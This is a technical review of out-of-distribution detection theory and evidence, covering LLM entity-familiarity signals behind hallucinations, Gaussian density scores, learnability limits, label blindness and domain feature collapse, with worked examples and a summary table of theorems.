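Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar names would miss many false answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model into two groups by how much the output changed when they blocked attention to the name. If the output changed a lot, the error relied on something the model had associated with the name, such as the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. If it changed little, the model was guessing without much help from the name.

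In Llama, names that led to guesses had shorter feature vectors than names that led to correct answers, by about 5% in the middle layers. Names that led to associated errors had vectors about as long as those for correct answers. Methods that detect errors from internal activity had AUROCs of roughly 86% to 93% for guesses but only 48% to 69% for associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to decline questions where it would otherwise guess, and it declined 82% of them. When they instead trained it to decline questions where it would make associated errors, it declined only 33%. The model learns to decline more easily when a name is unfamiliar than when its answer would be false, because its features distinguish unfamiliar names more clearly.

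The difference matters most for well-known subjects. For subjects in the lowest third of popularity levels, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were guesses and 1% were associated errors. At the highest level, 34% were guesses and 14% were associated errors.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a similar contrast in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measures of how widely activity spreads across a layer's units separated well-known from invented names with AUROCs of 95% to 100% at every size. Among the well-known names, the same measures separated right from wrong answers no better than the uncertainty of the first output token did.

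### Weak responses and dedicated signals

The shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar names resemble the weak responses of image classifiers to unfamiliar images. Both fit the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that novelty detectors respond to the absence of familiar features. A latent that becomes active for unknown names can fit it too, even though it looks like a dedicated novelty signal, because the latent may be active by default and switched off by recognition. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the strength of recognition. A famous name with $r = 2$ gives 0, and an invented one with $r = 0.1$ gives 0.9. The unit responds strongly to the invented name even though the network has learned nothing about it.

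Pretraining may reward a familiarity signal in a way that ordinary image classification does not. Natural text contains many names that appear only a few times. A model can lower its loss by making specific predictions after a famous name and predicting general frequencies after an obscure one. Hedging has no comparable benefit for an image classifier, because every training picture belongs to a listed class. This explanation is a conjecture, and one result counts somewhat against it. Zucchet and colleagues found that gradually adding new people during training left their models about as overconfident about unseen people.

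The multi-view theorems concern a two-layer convolutional classifier, so they do not cover any of these language models, which have many layers and attention and predict tokens whose frequencies vary enormously. The theorems therefore do not prove that pretraining produces known-entity features or that unfamiliar names leave those features inactive. Zucchet and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis of a simplified fact-learning task, in which a model with linear attention went through a similar sequence of phases, but that analysis is about how a model learns facts about the names it trains on.

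## Guarantees that assume an idealised classifier

The multi-view theorems follow gradient descent from random weights, but they cover only a small network and its errors on familiar classes. Most theorems about detection itself assume that the finished classifier has some convenient property, then show which unfamiliar inputs a detector can find. The guarantee for MahaVar, for example, assumes a relaxed form of neural collapse, and the one for GradPCA assumes that the gradients of familiar inputs occupy exactly as many directions as there are classes. How well such a result applies to a real network depends on whether training produces the assumed property.

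### Gaussian features and density

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that features follow the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, with a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one shared covariance, and that the $k$ classes are equally common. Their ideal detector accepts an input if the probability density of familiar inputs is high enough at its feature vector $h$. Under these assumptions the density is

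$$p(h) = \frac{1}{k\beta}\sum_c e^{-d_c^2(h)/2}$$

where $d_c^2(h)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $h$ to $\mu_c$ and $\beta$ is a constant. They propose the logarithm of the sum as a score:

$$\text{GEM}(h) = \log\sum_c e^{-d_c^2(h)/2} = \log p(h) + \log(k\beta)$$

GEM differs from the log density only by a constant, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

MSP and energy can fail even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose there is one feature, $h$, and two classes with means 2 and −2, each with variance 1. The logits $2h-2$ and $-2h-2$ give exactly the right class probabilities.

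| Feature $h$ | MSP | Energy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at a class mean | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, between the classes | 0.5 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 6, far outside | 1.0000 | 10.00 | −8.00 |

MSP and energy both rank the far point as the most familiar, although it has by far the lowest density. Subtracting $h^2/2$ from both logits would turn the energy into GEM. But this would not change the class probabilities or the cross-entropy loss, so minimising the loss does not favour it.

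A further theorem assumes that unfamiliar features are also Gaussian, with the same covariance and a mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$. If $\delta_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance (not squared) between $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\mu_c$, the average of $e^{\text{GEM}}$ over unfamiliar inputs is at most

$$\sum_c\left[\Pr\!\left(d(h,\mu_{\text{out}}) \ge \delta_c/2\right) + e^{-\delta_c^2/8}\right]$$

where $d$ is the same kind of distance. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. An input within $\delta_c/2$ of $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is at least $\delta_c/2$ from $\mu_c$, so it contributes little to the sum, and any other input contributes at most 1 per class. Both terms vanish as the distance grows. In a layer with 512 units, however, a typical Gaussian point is already about 22.6 from its own mean, so the bound is weak unless $\delta_c$ is well above 45.

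More classes can make detection harder. Suppose the class means lie in perpendicular directions from $\mu_{\text{out}}$, each at distance 3. Average $e^{\text{GEM}}$ is then higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones by 0.80 with two classes and 0.05 with ten, but lower by 0.05 with eleven, in units of the average contribution of an input's own class. The gap shrinks because the unfamiliar inputs lie in the middle, where the tails of all the classes add up. A detector that knew the density of the unfamiliar inputs could do better by using the ratio of the two densities, so the density of familiar inputs alone is the ideal score only by Morteza and Li's definition.

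On real networks, GEM, the score derived from the theory, improved little on existing scores. Morteza and Li tested 40-layer wide residual networks on six OOD sets. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 57.0% with both GEM and the Mahalanobis score, against 73.6% with energy. For CIFAR-10, it was 37.2% with GEM, 37.0% with Mahalanobis and 33.0% with energy. GEM and Mahalanobis give nearly the same results because the logarithm of the sum exceeds its largest exponent by at most $\log k$, or 4.6 for 100 classes, which is small compared with typical squared distances in a wide layer. Müller and Hein also measured widely varying feature norms, which shows that real features depart from the assumed Gaussian shape.

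### When no detector can succeed

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on the more general question of whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs whatever their distribution. The algorithm receives $n$ familiar, labelled examples and chooses a classifier from a fixed family, such as all networks of a given size. The classifier may also answer "unfamiliar". Detection is learnable if the average error of the chosen classifier approaches the lowest possible in the family as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

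Let $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ be a classifier's error on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $\alpha$ the share of unfamiliar inputs at test time. Learnability requires that, for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1,

$$\inf_f\left[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(f) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(f)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_f R_{\text{in}}(f) + \alpha\inf_f R_{\text{out}}(f)$$

where $\inf$ is the lowest value that classifiers in the family can approach. In other words, doing well on one kind of input must not require doing worse on the other.

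Overlap between the distributions breaks this condition. Suppose there are only two pictures, A and B. Familiar inputs are A or B with equal probability, and unfamiliar inputs are always B. Accepting both pictures gives an error of $\alpha$, and rejecting only B gives $(1-\alpha)/2$. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the best possible error is 0.25, even though accepting both makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting B makes none on unfamiliar ones. Accepting B is better only if $\alpha$ is below 1/3. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm can always choose correctly.

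Detection is therefore not learnable over all possible distributions for any family with at least two different accept-or-reject rules. Suppose instead that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some network size then makes detection learnable over all such distributions if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number is very large. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ pictures. With a single familiar class, the family must also contain almost every possible accept-or-reject rule, and no practical network comes close to this.

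A nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit of unlimited data if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the input space is closed and bounded, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Near out-of-distribution inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of that case open.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results depend on requiring one rate for all distributions. They become positive if the number of examples needed may vary with the distribution.

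The impossibility theorems cover every algorithm, including gradient descent, while the positive theorems show only that some suitable algorithm exists. Neither kind lets us predict how well a particular network will detect a particular test set. A detector can achieve a high AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN even though no detector works for everything.

### Label blindness

A detector can also fail because the network has discarded information the detector needs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) use information theory to study this case in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* The entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $z$. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits of information that $b$ contains about $a$, and it is zero if the two are independent.

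They assume that training finds a representation $z$ of the input $x$ that keeps everything needed for the training task $y$ and minimises

$$L = I(x;z) - \beta\,I(z;y)$$

The first term penalises everything the representation retains, and the second rewards information about the task.

One example is a set of pictures of circles and squares in four colours, with all combinations equally common. The shape takes one bit to record and the colour takes two. The task is to name the shape, and $\beta$ is 2.

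| What $z$ keeps | Bits about the picture | Bits about the shape | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape and colour | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping only the shape gives the lowest loss. More generally, suppose the input consists of independent parts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_1$ alone determines the task. The theorem states that the best representation then satisfies $I(x_2;z) = 0$. The proof uses the fact that every representation sufficient for the task contains the same amount of information about it, so the second term of the loss is fixed. If $z$ is a deterministic function of the input, the first term is $H(z)$. The sufficient representation with the lowest entropy therefore has the lowest loss, and including any information about $x_2$ would increase that entropy.

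A red circle and a yellow circle then have the same representation, so every score computed from it is the same for both. Yang, Yu and Desell extend this to colours missing from the training set, such as purple, arguing that leaving out a colour does not change the distribution of shapes. Their conclusion holds only if the network treats new colours as it treats the old ones. Training does not guarantee this, because a network could ignore the differences between the four training colours and still respond to purple without changing its training loss.

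The result also has an approximate version, based on Fano's inequality. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar and the representation contains 0.1 bits of information about which ones, any detector misclassifies at least 31.6% of all inputs. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

To test the idea, the researchers randomly held out a quarter of the classes in three datasets and used the pictures in them as OOD inputs. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on class labels with three methods that use no labels. SimCLR trains a network to give altered copies of the same picture similar features, and rotation training makes it predict how far a picture has been turned. The third method masks parts of each picture and measures how well a diffusion model fills them in. The table gives AUROC in percent.

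| Training and score | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Filling in masked parts | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

Most results from training without labels are close to chance, as the theory predicts when the training task has little to do with the classes. A network can learn to match two copies of a face without learning much about its expression. But nobody measured how independent the tasks and classes were, and SimCLR's 64.4% on food shows that the network learned some information relevant to the classes. SimCLR also did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike.

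### Training on a single kind of image

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (December 2025) applied the same argument to classifiers trained with labels. A network that classifies tissue in microscope slides never has to tell a slide from a photograph of a house number. The features that distinguish slides from other images, which they call domain features, don't help it tell one tissue from another. Their theorem assumes that domain features $x_d$ are independent of class features and that all training images come from one domain. The best representation $z$ under the same loss then contains no information about the domain features, or $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

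If the domain features are exactly the same in all training images, their mutual information with any representation is zero over the training data, even one that copies the whole image. So the equation alone does not imply that the network will ignore a change of domain. Whether it does again depends on how it generalises to inputs it has never seen.

The experiments used 11 datasets, each limited to one kind of image, such as satellite pictures, playing cards or colon tissue. The researchers held out a third of the classes to test detection within the domain and used eight other datasets, including MNIST and chest X-rays, to test it across domains. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, excluding a rock dataset that behaved differently. DINOv2 is a network pretrained without labels on varied images.

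| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbours in frozen DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The domain filter first rejects images that lie too far from the training images in DINOv2's features. An ordinary detector then checks the rest using the classifier's own features. The filter almost solves the problem of detecting images from other domains, without affecting the detection of new classes, but it works poorly when the training set contains outliers. In the rock dataset, outliers such as a marble countertop raised the distance limit so much that FPR95 on other domains was still 52.5%. Setting the limit to cover 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered this to 27.9%.

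These results show that supervised networks can be surprisingly bad at rejecting images from other domains. For the colon dataset, MSP had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over the eight other datasets and 38.2% on MNIST. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the average as the figure for MNIST.) But the results do not show that the networks discarded the domain information. If they had, and nothing else distinguished the images, every detector using the network's features would have an FPR95 of about 95%. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 12.5% on the same network, so the features still differed considerably, and MSP missed most of the difference.

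Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly. By Fano's inequality, a good detector proves that a representation contains the relevant information, but a poor one does not prove that the information is missing. The filter's success therefore shows that DINOv2 retains this information, but does not show that the classifier discards it.

### A teacher for the neglected directions

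The same five researchers proposed a remedy in March 2026. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the network learns to predict part of a frozen DINOv2 teacher's features while it learns to classify. The training target leaves out the directions in which the teacher's class averages differ:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the teacher's feature vector, $\mu$ is its average over the training set, and $P_{\text{cls}}$ keeps only the class directions. If the teacher's class averages differ only in the first coordinate, a centred vector of (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). An extra output head predicts this vector from the student's features, and the loss is

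$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\!\left(g(h(x)),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\right)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $g$ is the extra head and $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. After training, the researchers discard the teacher and the extra head, so detection costs no more than before.

The accompanying theorem concerns nearest-neighbour distances. If familiar and unfamiliar features differ by at most about $\varepsilon$ along the class directions, and both have a typical length of at most $\tau$ outside them, the distributions of their scores must be close. The published bound on the difference is $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$, but the second term should be proportional to $\tau$. For example, if the two groups match exactly along the class directions and only the unfamiliar features extend 0.1 outside them, the distances can differ by 0.1, while $4\tau^2$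 is 0.04. The corrected result still supports the main idea, that a detector has little information for telling the groups apart if both collapse onto the same directions.

To see how far real networks had collapsed, the researchers computed the effective rank of the features, which is 5 if the features vary equally in five directions and in no others. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, which is close to full collapse. It was about 13 times the number of classes for pictures of garbage and about 62 times for rocks.

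The theorem's claim about unfamiliar inputs fits the results less well. With ordinary training, unfamiliar images had more feature length outside the class directions than familiar ones in 38 of 40 splits of the data, so the signal had shrunk but not disappeared. The rock results also fit the theory poorly. A network that keeps so many directions should detect inputs from other domains well, but in the December experiments the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 44.2% for rocks, far worse than for colon tissue. The rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images, and they vary a lot, which may make almost anything look familiar.

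The table shows the effect of the teacher on a ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets. FPR95 here is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Score | Test | Ordinary training | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Other domains | 25.6 | 13.9 |
| ViM | Other domains | 26.4 | 15.7 |
| Mahalanobis | New classes, same domain | 70.1 | 59.1 |
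| ViM | New classes, same domain | 70.1 | 60.7 |

The teacher's features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains and 81.2% on new classes, so the student recovered only part of the teacher's advantage on the first but did much better on the second. Its improvement on new classes suggests that the teacher provides generally useful features, not just information about the domain. When the student was also a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis figure for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

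### Does gradient descent discard this much?

Both blindness theorems describe the minimum of a loss that ordinary training does not use. Cross-entropy has no term that penalises extra information. If a network gives every training picture a slightly different feature vector, the vector identifies the picture, and $I(x;z)$ is as large as it can be. Exact collapse would give all pictures in a class the same feature vector, but in practice some variation within classes usually remains.

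A network may also contain the irrelevant information before training begins. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested simple classifiers on the upper layers of untrained networks. The classifiers identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and from ResNet-50. A network trained on shape would therefore have to erase colour information that it started with. Weight decay and the growth of class directions may weaken this information without removing it.

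Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved that feature contamination occurs in two-layer ReLU networks, which is more direct evidence against minimal representations. In the example of shapes and colours, a unit active mainly for circles would also learn the colours that circles happen to have. The network in the multi-view model also memorises the noise in individual pictures, which a minimal representation would discard.

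Approximate blindness is therefore more realistic than strict blindness. A trained network can retain information about colour or domain that is too faint for a commonly used score to detect, but that another score, or a classifier trained for the purpose, can still detect.

### The main theorems and their assumptions

The last four columns separate what each theorem assumes from what its proof establishes about training and what experiments have found.

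| Theorem | Data | Classifier | Proved about training from a random start | Evidence on real networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel (Lee, Xiao and colleagues) | Any fixed training set | Infinitely wide | Output at every time; inputs with zero similarity to the training data keep their initial output | Wide networks come close, but ordinary ones change their kernel |
| Distillation error equals ensemble variance (Zanger and colleagues) | Any fixed training set | Infinitely wide, fixed kernel | Equality after training, averaged over random starts | Small networks agree better as width grows |
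| Multi-view learning (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Two perpendicular features per class, very many classes | Two-layer convolutional, smoothed ReLU | Learns one feature for almost every class; distillation adds the others | CIFAR results fit in outline |
| Midpoint Mixup (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Two features per class | Two-layer convolutional | Learns both features | Gains on images modified to have several features |
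| Feature contamination (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) | Two classes, perpendicular core and background features | One hidden ReLU layer | Learns background features too | Similar signs in deeper networks |
| Loss of signal (Kang and colleagues) | OOD features miss the direction each layer passes on | ReLU layers without offsets | Final direction of the weights, under further conditions | Signal shrinks for many shifted inputs, with exceptions |
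| Confidence far away (Hein and colleagues) | Inputs scaled up without limit | Almost any ReLU network | Nothing; holds for given weights | Real images have limited pixel values |
| Norm as hidden confidence (Park and colleagues) | Low hidden confidence on OOD inputs | Features aligned with a hidden classifier | Nothing | Works on CIFAR-10; the plain norm fails on ImageNet |
| Variance of distances (Kim and Yoon) | OOD features nearly perpendicular to class averages | Relaxed neural collapse, also on new ID inputs | Nothing | Small gains; networks partly meet the assumptions |
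| Density score (Morteza and Li) | Equally common classes | Gaussian class features, shared covariance | Nothing | About equal to Mahalanobis |
| Learnability limits (Fang and colleagues) | Wide range of ID and OOD distributions | Any from a fixed family | Limits cover all algorithms | Particular test sets can still be easy |
| Label blindness (Yang, Yu and Desell) | Independent parts, one irrelevant to the task | Smallest sufficient representation | Nothing | Methods without labels often near chance on held-out classes |
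| Domain feature collapse (Yang, Kar and colleagues) | One domain, independent class features | Smallest sufficient representation | Nothing | Weak detection of other domains, but much information remains |
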